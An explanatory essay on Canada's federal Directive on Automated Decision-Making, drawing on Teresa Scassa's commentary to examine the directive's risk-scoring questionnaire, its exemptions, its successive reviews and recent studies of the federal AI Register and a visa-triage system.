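# Teresa Scassa on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

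## What the directive requires and how a system is scored

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy that governs how Canada's federal departments use software to make decisions about people and businesses or help officials make them. It took effect on 1 April 2019 and applies to simple rule-based programs as well as to machine learning and generative AI. Before a department starts using such a system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risk. The higher the score, the more precautions the department must take.

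Teresa Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa and has written about the directive since about 2020. She has served on the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and on the panel that advised Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, on its digital strategy. Her main study of the directive is a 2021 article in the UBC Law Review, *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making*, in which she assesses it against the legal principles that already bind officials who make decisions without software.

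### A visa application, with and without software

Suppose an immigration officer refuses a woman's application for a visa to visit Canada. The refusal is an administrative decision because the officer acts under powers that Parliament has granted and the refusal affects her legal interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists eligibility for entry to Canada as an example of such a decision, along with permits, benefits, public service appointments and the approval of drugs.

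A visa officer owes an applicant procedural fairness, the legal duty of public bodies to give affected people a fair process. This can mean telling her about a doubt over her documents, letting her respond before refusing the visa, and giving her reasons for the decision. The law requires more process when more is at stake, so a person facing deportation can expect more than a tourist.

If she thinks the refusal was unlawful, unreasonable or unfair, she can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. A judge then examines the decision and the way the officer reached it. If the judge agrees with her, a different officer usually decides the application again, since the judge does not normally grant the visa.

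If a program had flagged her file for closer scrutiny before the officer opened it, the officer would still sign the refusal, but part of the judgment would have come from a system that she cannot see and that the officer may be unable to explain. The directive covers such a program because it defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. Producing a score or summary for an officer to read is enough to count, though the directive does not apply to some institutions and kinds of system.

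### Authority and versions

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the administration of the federal government. Its department, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, writes and interprets the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the Chief Information Officer of Canada, who works there, maintains the questionnaire. The April 2023 version of the directive rests on the same authority as a broader Treasury Board policy on government services and technology. That authority comes from the Financial Administration Act, which gives the Board its administrative powers.

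The directive is therefore an instruction from the centre of government to its departments. They must follow it, and the April 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure the Act permits. But the directive gives the visa applicant no new right to enforce. In each department, the person responsible is the assistant deputy minister whose program uses the system, or someone else the department's head names.

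The directive has gone through several versions:

- **1 April 2019:** The directive took effect. Departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.
- **March 2021:** The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) came out on 29 March.
- **25 April 2023:** Amendments followed the government's third review of the directive, as the Chief Information Officer announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Existing systems had a year to meet the changed duties on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review. New systems had six months.
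- **24 June 2025:** The current version took effect.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out proposed wording for a new version. The final text did not follow that draft exactly. Peer review was subsection 6.3.6 in the draft and is 6.3.7 in the government's current guidance, and the duty to consult lawyers moved from 6.3.10 to 6.3.12. The draft shows what officials wanted to change but does not establish the wording now in force.

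### The duties, in order

**Impact assessment.** The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current guidance on the questionnaire, says departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the final results in English and French on the federal Open Government Portal. They must then review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Departments largely decide how often to schedule reviews, but the Secretariat suggests more frequent ones for systems that handle many cases or score at level III or IV.

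From level II up, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text of the directive required departments to tell people beforehand that an automated system would make the decision in whole or in part. Departments had to give this notice in plain language and through every service channel in use. At levels III and IV, they also had to publish a plain-language description of the system.

**Explanation.** The same text required the department to give people a meaningful explanation, after the decision, of how and why it was made. At level I, a published explanation of common results was enough. At higher levels, a client who lost a benefit or service, or who faced regulatory action, had to receive an explanation with the decision. The visa applicant could then learn something about her own refusal instead of reading a general account of the program.

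Before launching a system, departments had to develop processes to test its data and model for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect outcomes. Once the system was running, they had to monitor its results on a schedule. Both duties still apply at every impact level. Departments also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's standard method for examining how a measure affects people differently according to gender and other characteristics, though in April 2023 systems at level I were exempt. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft would also have required departments to test for accuracy and effects on human rights, and to record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system.

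Under the data governance requirements in the April 2023 text, departments had to confirm that the data were relevant, accurate and up to date. They also had to be able to trace the data a system used or generated, and they had to protect the data, control who could see them, and collect, keep and dispose of them lawfully.

**Peer review.** From level II upward, experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert for levels II and III, and at least two experts and two independent reports for level IV. Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private vendor, and they normally need five years of relevant experience. They start with the impact assessment.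 If they find errors in it that call for an update, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them, because the impact level decides which other duties apply.

The department picks its own peer reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and cautions against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but they have no power to stop a launch, and the department can reject their recommendations if it gives its reasons.

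**Human involvement.** The sharpest change in the scale is probably between levels II and III. In the April 2023 text, a system at level I or II could make a decision without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process had to include specific points at which a person could intervene, and a person had to make the final decision.

**Recourse.** Departments must tell clients how they can challenge a decision. The April 2023 wording covered "any applicable recourse options that are available to them", so departments had to tell clients about existing remedies but did not have to create new ones. For the visa applicant, the existing remedy would be judicial review. The November 2024 draft would have required departments to ensure that recourse was timely, effective and easy to access.

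Departments also had to publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system met the goals of its program. The current guidance refers to a further reporting duty in subsection 6.5.2. In the draft, that subsection required departments to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent before launching it.

The table shows the main duties that were stricter at higher impact levels in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text. The peer review row still matches current guidance. The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant.

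| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published description of the system | Same as level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
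| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

### How the questionnaire produces a level

So much depends on the impact level that the arithmetic behind it deserves a close look. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to reduce or manage the risk. It has grown over time: an older page for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gave 51 and 34. Each answer carries points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now distributes them like this:

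| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Impact and data together account for 107 of the 169 risk points, or 63%. The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. The data questions cover topics such as personal information, security classification and measures against bias. The design of the algorithm accounts for only 15 points.

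The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions. This is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions. This is the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. If it is lower, take nothing off.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. A result of 0 to 25% means level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50% level II (moderate), 51 to 75% level III (high) and 76 to 100% level IV (very high).

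In an invented example, a department builds a program that recommends whether to approve applications for a benefit. The program scores 92 out of 169 points on the risk questions, or 54%, which puts it at level III. It scores 60 out of 77 on the mitigation questions, or 78%. This is just below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the program stays at level III.

The department then improves its audit trail and privacy safeguards, completes the questionnaire again and earns 65 mitigation points, or 84%. It can now deduct 15% of 92, or 13.8 points. The score falls to 78.2 points, or 46%, and the program drops to level II. Under the April 2023 rules, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system, even though the program's purpose and the number of people it could harm would be the same.

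Mitigation therefore earns a deduction only if its score reaches 80%. Raising the score from 40% to 79%, or from 80% to 100%, changes nothing. The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a threshold, roughly 26 to 29%, 51 to 58% or 76 to 88%, and never by more than one level. Under the scoring arithmetic, a department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because full marks on the other mitigation questions give 67 points and 62 are enough.

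Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, because a well-tested system with a working appeal process is less dangerous than the same system without them. But the deduction can remove one safeguard, a human decision-maker, in return for others that serve different purposes. An audit trail helps an applicant show what went wrong after a refusal, but it does not ensure that an official reviews her file before the refusal is issued. If a department adopts measures later to meet the requirements of its level, it must complete a new assessment before they can lower that level.

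The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns few points or none. But it is not cautious for risk questions, where a department that has not found out how its system affects people can score lower than one that has looked and found a problem.

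Departments answer the questions about their own systems. The Secretariat recommends that they use a team from several disciplines, requires them to consult their lawyers, and oversees compliance. Peer reviewers also check the answers for systems at level II and above. Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the check most likely to find the mistake.

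## Which decisions and systems the directive leaves out

A department has to complete the impact assessment only if the directive applies to its system. For the first four years, the directive applied only to services for people and businesses outside the federal government, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text called "external services". It covered a program that ranked visa applicants, for example, but not one that ranked candidates for visa officer jobs.

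### Scassa's objection to the limit

Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, reported on an internal government review that criticised this limit. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, had obtained the unpublished 12-page working draft, dated 30 March 2021, through an access-to-information request. The reviewers pointed out that the directive did not apply to hiring, promotions, performance reviews or security monitoring in government buildings. They cited a press report about the Department of National Defence's move to use two AI services to help find candidates for a diversity recruitment campaign. They feared that unintended bias, frequent errors and opaque results could undermine fair hiring.

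When Reevely asked Scassa about the draft, she said she had seen the limit as a problem "right from the beginning". She asked how it could make sense to have fairness and governance for external services "but not fairness and governance when they're turned internally and inward". Her argument has three premises, though she stated only the second outright:

1. Automated tools can treat people unfairly, which is why the government wrote rules for them.
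2. The government also uses such tools internally, where they affect its employees and the people who apply to join them.
3. Unfair treatment is no less serious when the person affected is an employee or a job applicant.

If all three hold, the government needed a good reason to protect only outside clients, and Scassa could not see one.

The government could hardly dispute the first premise, and the National Defence services supported the second. The third is more debatable, because federal employees have unions and can file grievances, so they may need the directive less than visa applicants do. But a grievance procedure is little use to an employee who doesn't know that software ranked her, and none to a candidate from outside the government, who is as much an outsider to the department as a visa applicant is.

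Officials did not defend this omission strongly either. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies wrote in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the government had not designed the directive to address AI's risks to its own staff, which describes the original purpose but does not justify it. The three worked on data and AI policy at the Secretariat, and their report gave their team's position rather than the government's official view. They accepted that decisions about recruitment, staffing and pay can count as administrative decisions because of their legal significance. They also recalled that Amazon had found a bias against women in an experimental hiring system, which had learned from a decade of résumés mostly from men.

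Scassa told Reevely that the draft's emphasis on a wider scope was a good sign that the directive was "maturing", but she complained that the reviewers had no data on how departments used it.

### What the 2023 amendments changed

On 25 April 2023, the Government of Canada extended the directive to internal services, and gave hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees as examples. The Treasury Board's general policy on services already defined a client as someone who uses either internal or external services, so the government only had to remove the directive's words about external services to cover employees.

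The amendments also changed which systems the directive covers. The 2021 text applied to systems that "recommend or make" an administrative decision, and Bitar and colleagues found that departments took this to exclude software that played a smaller part. They said the intention had always been to cover any system that could influence a decision, even one that only recognised text in a client's documents. They suggested replacing "recommend" with a broader word such as "support". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instead chose to cover any system used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client".

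This answered the main part of Scassa's objection, because a department can no longer avoid the directive just by using a tool on its own staff. But some automated tools inside government still fall outside the rules, as she had observed. The directive covers an internal tool only if it contributes to an administrative decision. Bitar and colleagues expected most services that one department provides to another, such as email and data centres, to stay outside the directive unless they affected an individual employee's rights, interests or privileges.

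Many of these omissions are harmless. A forecast of how much fuel the fisheries patrol boats will need, one of the examples in Reevely's article, is not unfair to anyone. Software that tracks how staff work is a harder case. The directive clearly covers it once a manager uses its output in a performance review or to open an investigation. Until then, the department can argue that the software supports no administrative decision, even though constant monitoring may already be reducing employees' dignity and autonomy.

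### Five conditions and five cases

The Government of Canada's scope guide, in its version of 24 June 2025, sets five conditions. A system must meet all of them:

1. A federal department uses it.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It contributes to an administrative decision.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, meaning that it is in use and affects real clients.

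The Government of Canada's June 2024 version of the guide had the same five, so the basic test seems not to have changed in the new directive of June 2025. However, the guide's wording changed on what counts as production and which institutions are exempt.

If National Defence bought a program after April 2020 to pick the strongest résumés for interview, it would have to comply with the directive. Appointing someone to the public service is an administrative decision, the current guide lists résumé screening among the activities the directive covers, and National Defence is a department under the Financial Administration Act. The Canadian Armed Forces are not a department under that Act, so the directive would not apply if they used the same program to choose recruits.

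The directive does not cover a tool that only sorts files by a clear legal rule, such as the applicant's age or province, or checks that every mandatory field has an answer. It does cover a tool that sorts applications by complexity, whether the software worked out the criteria itself or officials wrote them using their own experience and judgment.

This line is sensible because if a regulation sets an unfair age limit, the fault lies with the regulation, not the software. It also settles a point that was in doubt in 2021, when Reevely reported that the directive left out algorithms that only decided what information an official would see. The directive now covers a system even if it only produces a score or summary for an official.

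**Face matching by police.** This example comes from the 2021 draft review, not from Scassa. Canadian police had used a face-matching tool from the American company Clearview AI until the public found out and privacy advocates objected. According to Reevely, the reviewers said the directive would not have covered the tool because the tool itself made no decisions. They also worried about algorithms that plan patrols or help identify suspects, which can strongly influence what officers do and may repeat past discrimination.

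The current guide, by contrast, covers the use of facial recognition to single people out for additional scrutiny, and it treats opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. A federal police force that opened an investigation because of a match would therefore probably have to comply with the directive. But the guide does not mention police, and a force could argue that identifying someone in a photograph comes before any administrative decision. City and provincial police are outside the directive in any case, because it binds only federal departments.

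The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed listing uses of AI that the government should prohibit. Examples included collecting facial images indiscriminately to build a database, and taking police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime. The Secretariat planned to put the list in a different instrument, the Directive on Service and Digital.

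The directive does not apply to systems built before April 2020. It would not cover, for example, a program that a department bought in 2019 to score benefit claims for the risk of fraud. The department could install security patches, move the program to new servers and carry out routine retraining without bringing it under the directive. It must treat the program as new if it upgrades the analysis, applies the program to a different group of clients or uses it for another service.

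Of the five conditions, the cut-off date has the least to do with fairness. Wrongly flagging a claimant does the same harm whether the department bought the program before or after that date. The cut-off presumably spares departments from reassessing old software, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old system as it is instead of improving it. Retraining brings an old system under the directive only if it significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities, yet even modest retraining can change which claimants the program flags.

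According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a post by a company that sells help with impact assessments, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems developed or bought before 24 June 2025 into compliance with the 2025 version. The government's guide of 24 June 2025 still excludes unmodified systems from before April 2020, so the deadline most likely applied to systems built or bought between April 2020 and June 2025.

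The directive still applies to a system called a pilot if, for example, a department tries it on a few hundred real applications and officers use its scores. It does not apply if the department runs the system on sample data in a test environment. The government says this is because the requirements should not "unduly burden researchers or discourage exploration" of new technology. The 2021 draft reviewers, however, suggested that the government consider whether and how to control experiments with AI tools that were not yet ready for use.

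A silent trial, in which the program scores real applications but officers never see the results, falls somewhere in between. In June 2024, the Government of Canada defined production as a system performing its intended purpose on client information in the real world, which could arguably include such a trial. The 2025 wording requires an impact on real clients, so the trial is now more clearly exempt. That seems reasonable as long as the scores stay hidden, because no applicant's result depends on them and the government's privacy and security rules still apply.

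### Exempt institutions and national security

About 97 federal institutions count as departments under the directive. The most important institution outside it is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which Button describes as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. The agency is exempt because of the law that created it. Invest in Canada Hub, a much smaller body that promotes foreign investment, is exempt for a similar reason.

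This is a legal explanation, not an argument that taxpayers need less protection. The reasoning behind Scassa's 2021 objection also applies here, although she did not mention the agency in her interview with Reevely. An automated assessment can be just as unfair to a taxpayer as to someone claiming a benefit from a department that must follow the directive. The agency could still adopt the requirements voluntarily. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text allowed agencies outside the directive to sign agreements to do so.

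The same text exempted agents of Parliament, the independent offices that oversee the government on Parliament's behalf, such as the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and the Chief Electoral Officer. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed removing this exemption to bring more organisations under the directive. The government's November 2024 draft omitted the exemption. The June 2024 scope guide still mentioned it and the June 2025 guide does not, so the government probably removed it. The Canada Revenue Agency's position did not change, because the Treasury Board cannot amend an Act of Parliament by rewriting a policy.

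National security systems are also outside the directive, under the broader Policy on Service and Digital. The government says publishing details about them could harm national security. That justifies keeping some information secret, but not skipping bias testing, which a department can do without publishing anything. The government largely accepts this in its scope guide. It says departments that use such systems for administrative decisions should meet every requirement they can without endangering security, and that some could even publish an impact assessment because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. But this is only advice, and the government describes its approach as still "evolving".

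Departments that the directive fully covers can also ask for an exception to particular requirements. The department must explain why it cannot comply, and the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

### Generative AI, agents and policing

The scope conditions were easier to apply when a department bought one program for one task. An official can now use the same general chatbot to translate an email and to summarise an applicant's file. Scassa discusses this problem in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, her comment on the government's planned public list of its AI systems, made in a consultation that closed on 31 March 2026. She mainly asks which uses the government should disclose on that list, but part of her answer also concerns the directive.

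Scassa distinguishes occasional from systematic use of generative AI. An official who asks a chatbot to translate a single email or summarise background reading may not need to disclose it. If an organisation decides to use generative AI routinely to summarise material in its administrative processes, she thinks it should have to disclose this and might need to complete an impact assessment. She gives the example of summarising evidence or submissions to an agency or tribunal.

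A summary produced by software can affect the outcome of a case without recommending anything. If the software leaves out a medical report, the decision-maker may never learn that the report exists. A tool that an agency uses every day can make this kind of omission in thousands of cases.

The government's scope guide already covers part of Scassa's example. It includes summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility, and excludes summaries of news articles for colleagues. This test depends on the summary's purpose, regardless of how often officials make one. Read literally, it could apply to an officer who pastes a single applicant's file into a chatbot. But the directive's duties are designed for a planned project with a responsible assistant deputy minister and a launch date, and one-off use has neither. Scassa's distinction would help departments decide when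 officers' regular use of a tool has become a system that they need to assess.

Another test Scassa considers is whether the use of generative AI is public-facing. Disclosure may matter less for purely internal work than for decisions or communication with the public. But she notes that an internal summary can end up shaping a policy document or a public consultation. The directive would not usually apply to such work, since research and drafting do not directly affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

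Scassa's only comment on AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, is that the government will have to think about how to record their use. The scope guide does not mention agents by name, but its wording would probably cover one that gathered information about an applicant and passed an assessment to an officer, because the guide includes systems that make one or more of the decisions leading to a final one.

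Scassa's comments on policing also concern disclosure rather than the directive's scope. She accepts that revealing which systems the government uses for national security or to protect against cyberattacks may be against the public interest. She sees law enforcement as more mixed. Some fraud detection algorithms may call for more discretion, but she thinks transparency about predictive policing and facial recognition is "squarely in the public interest". She notes that the Dutch government's register has 13 entries related to policing, including both technologies.

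## Whether the reviews show that the directive works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times, mainly to decide what its text should include rather than to assess what the directive has achieved. The text shows whether the duty to test for bias covers a system's model as well as its data, but not how many departments ran the tests, what they found or whether they fixed any problems.

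In October 2021, Scassa told Reevely that the unpublished draft review covered the directive's text but not "how the directive has functioned". She asked whether anyone was using it, how often, for which programs and how effective it had been. By then, departments had completed only two impact assessments.

The reviewers had only two assessments to evaluate, and the low number needed explaining. Departments might have launched very few systems covered by the directive, or launched many and ignored it. The reviewers could only have found out by asking the departments.

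### The review cycle

At first, the directive required a review every six months. On that schedule, the Secretariat would have finished about eight reviews by April 2023, but it finished three. The first (2020–21) led to clearer requirements and stronger rules on transparency and quality, and the second (2021–22) led to guidelines on interpreting the directive.

Bitar and colleagues argued in the third review that the six-month interval between reviews caused policy and operational problems. In April 2023, the Government of Canada extended the interval to two years and allowed the Chief Information Officer to request extra reviews in between.

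The longer interval between reviews should make it easier to study the directive's effects. Six months may be enough to correct wording, but a department can easily take longer to build a system, launch it and collect results. But faults in the rules may also last longer, and people consulted in 2022 warned against weakening oversight.

But more time will not help if reviewers do not look for results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the reviews as a way to keep up with trends in AI and gradually refine the directive's text, and says they "are not intended to be exhaustive".

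### The third review

Bitar and colleagues did report some evidence that departments were using the directive. Departments had published five impact assessments by spring 2022. The three officials attributed the low number to the directive's April 2020 cut-off date and to the pandemic, which had diverted staff and money. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered.

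That last possibility is the most troubling, because the directive had been in force for three years. The Secretariat could easily have checked it by asking departments what they knew about the directive and which systems they were running.

The officials also said that the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone for breaking the directive. The government's compliance framework allows consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Departments may have been complying, or their breaches may have gone undetected, and five published assessments are too few to tell which.

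The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted in two rounds. It received 20 submissions between April and July, according to its summary of the first round, *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022). In the autumn round, it received 17 written submissions and held roundtables with the Canadian Human Rights Commission, public service unions and others, according to a second report under the same title.

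Federal government bodies sent about 23 of the 37 submissions. The rest came from academics, civil society groups, unions, other governments and agents of Parliament. Neither report has a category for people who had been subject to an automated decision, although civil society groups may have spoken for some of them.

Even so, the participants raised much the same concern as Scassa. In the first round, some asked the Secretariat to create a public register of systems, examine whether the existing requirements worked, and find out whether the duty on recourse helped people challenge decisions. In the second, they complained that the public could not tell whether departments were complying, and called for open data and external oversight. The Secretariat replied that it would use its existing assessments of departmental management to check compliance with the transparency rules. It also promised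 guidance on monitoring and reporting.

Apart from the wider scope, the main changes that the government adopted in April 2023 were these:

| Subject | Before | Adopted in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Deadline for publication unclear | Department publishes it before launch |
| Peer review | No duty to publish the findings | Department publishes the review or a summary before launch |
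| Bias testing | Data only | Data and the system's underlying model |
| Explanation | "Meaningful explanation" not defined | Stronger requirements |
| Questionnaire | Already had a section on business drivers | More questions on reasons for automation, and questions on effects on people with disabilities |

The change to bias testing closed a gap in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text, under which a department could check its data without ever testing whether the model treated groups differently. During the consultation, the Secretariat had also proposed that explanations to refused clients cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and why the decision followed.

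None of these amendments shows that departments changed their behaviour. But the publication rules make it easier to find out whether they did, because outsiders can read an assessment and a peer review and compare them with what happens to applicants.

### The fourth review

The fourth review began in summer 2024. Staff started with literature reviews and a survey of law and practice in other jurisdictions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a web page from the consultation period. The Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024) then invited comments through virtual sessions and a questionnaire open from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025.

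This time the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed compliance first among its seven topics and said it wanted to "increase and verify" compliance. The November 2024 draft would require departments to submit a signed summary of how each system met the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries, and the Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments applied the directive and recommend improvements.

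An annual overview would largely answer Scassa's question of whether anyone was using the directive. It would be less useful for judging effects, because departments would write their summaries before launching a system, when they could only describe how they expected it to perform.

Another proposal would produce better evidence by requiring departments to use their records of complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides to find and correct problems. For example, if officers kept overriding a program's advice on one group of applicants, the department would have a reason to investigate the program.

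The Secretariat also proposed several changes to the duties themselves:

- Departments would have to give notice even for level I systems.
- At levels III and IV, a refused client would learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it.
- Departments could no longer satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing a system's specifications in an academic journal, because a journal was unlikely to examine the ethical questions as well as the technical ones.

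Some of these proposals appear to have gone ahead, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire is now longer and its current guidance includes a further reporting duty.

The older duty to publish results has received less support. Since 2019, departments have had to report how effectively and efficiently their systems meet program goals. More than five years later, during the consultation for the fourth review, the Secretariat still listed its guidance on this as "upcoming".

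### Published assessments and the AI Register

The number of published assessments grew from two in October 2021 to five in spring 2022 and 18 in spring 2024. Bitar and colleagues had expected an increase as more projects came under the directive. The total was still small for a government with more than 200 departments and agencies, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems needed an assessment.

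The AI Register seems to offer a comparison. Treasury Board President Shafqat Ali released the trial version on 28 November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register covered more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. Scassa counted 409 entries, each with 23 categories of data, some of which repeat the same information in English and French.

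The figures 409 and 18 have different dates and cover different systems, so the difference of 391 is not the number of assessments that departments skipped. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, AI that plays no part in administrative decisions needs no assessment, so a chatbot that helps staff find a form would normally be exempt.

Other entries in the register fall outside the directive for different reasons. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the systems were still in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Some may date from before April 2020. Others belong to exempt institutions, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which has a system that looks for fraudulent transactions.

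The register also leaves out some systems that the directive can cover, such as simple rule-based programs that are not AI. Das and colleagues found no entry under the name Chinook, an immigration department tool that shows officers visa files in condensed form. Officers have used it since 2018, and lawyers have criticised it for encouraging generic refusals.

Many visa applicants worry about Chinook, which is missing from the register, possibly because the department says it is built on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. Because of its age, Chinook is probably also exempt from the directive and its required impact assessment, unless the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

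Das and colleagues also cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. The figure is worrying, but it has the same weakness, because the directive may not have required assessments for all 303.

### What the register study found

Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They counted features such as users, developers and stage of development, then coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers the technology, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgment of staff. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three. They did not calculate agreement between independent coders.

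They found that 86% of the systems were meant for government employees. This figure describes who operates the systems, so it doesn't show how many affect the public. For example, one system on the register highlights details for government officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers, and its output could influence whether someone gets a job in Canada.

About 21% of the systems used personal information, and 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used. The entries seldom described how staff learned to interpret a system's output or what happened when it made a mistake. The entry for the border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, gives almost no detail about how officers check its flags. The system flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register.

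Das and colleagues also saw few signs of completed impact assessments in the entries and suggested that departments were not fully meeting the requirement. This is weak evidence of a breach, because neither they nor Scassa mention a field for impact assessments among the register's categories. A department could have published an assessment without its entry showing it. The Government of Canada did use published assessments as a source for the register, along with access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

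The study gives Scassa's concern limited support. Das and colleagues examined only descriptions of systems, so they cannot say whether the directive prevents unfair decisions. But they do show that the public cannot tell from the register whether it does.

### What the visa study found

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined one system, which sorts applications for temporary resident visas from people outside Canada. They compared the system's impact assessment and peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

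The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically. Only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the system's rules or its analysis of the file. The immigration department assessed the system at level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

In this case, the directive's process appears to have worked as intended. The department published its assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The reviewers praised the method's clarity and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept its simpler decision trees because they were easier to explain. This is the kind of evidence Scassa found missing in 2021, though it covers only one system.

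The published documents still left a lot out. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, and the department had not published many of the records behind its answers, including those on bias testing. It mentioned testing for gender bias but said little about bias based on nationality or wealth, which worried applicants far more.

To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read those about temporary visas, roughly 5% of the total. People compared cases to work out how much money was enough or whether a US visa would help. One described a friend who had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover despite reporting $1,500 for the stay.

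The researchers identified three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. Applicants could not see how officers judged their files. They believed the same rules affected people differently depending on nationality. They also suffered from long waits, which the assessment barely treated as a harm. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances in later applications.

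It is hard to say how much of this concerns the software. The people posting did not know how the system had sorted their files, and every refusal came from an officer. Long waits can have many causes, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. The researchers do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion.

The study is more convincing about explanations. A department can publish its assessment and peer review on time and still leave applicants unsure why they were refused. Testing the directive's effects would require asking refused applicants whether they understood the reasons and knew how to challenge them, and checking whether similar applicants from different countries were treated similarly.

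### Scassa's proposals for the register

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa called the register and related disclosures positive developments. She also thinks it matters that the register is public. Ontario requires its ministries to report their uses of AI, but those reports stay inside government. The changes she proposed in early 2026 would make the federal register better evidence of how the directive works.

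Scassa wants each entry to link to the system's impact assessment, its privacy assessment and any other published evaluation. If an evaluation is not fully public, the entry could still show whether the department has done one and the date of its last update. This would solve much of the problem of comparing 18 assessments with 409 systems. An entry should also show whether the directive applies, because otherwise a missing link could mean either that the system is exempt or that the department broke the rules.

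Scassa also suggests stating whether a person oversees the system and at what stage. That would help with a system like Fuzzy Search, because an officer who checks every flag offers more protection than one who sees only the final list.

Scassa's questions about performance are the closest to her 2021 complaint. She asks whether systems reduce backlogs, save money, replace staff or generate complaints, and where the public can find audits and other reports. Complaints matter most here, because savings and speed would not show that decisions were fair. Figures on successful challenges would also be useful. Scassa does not want to overload the register and would accept links to information that departments publish elsewhere.

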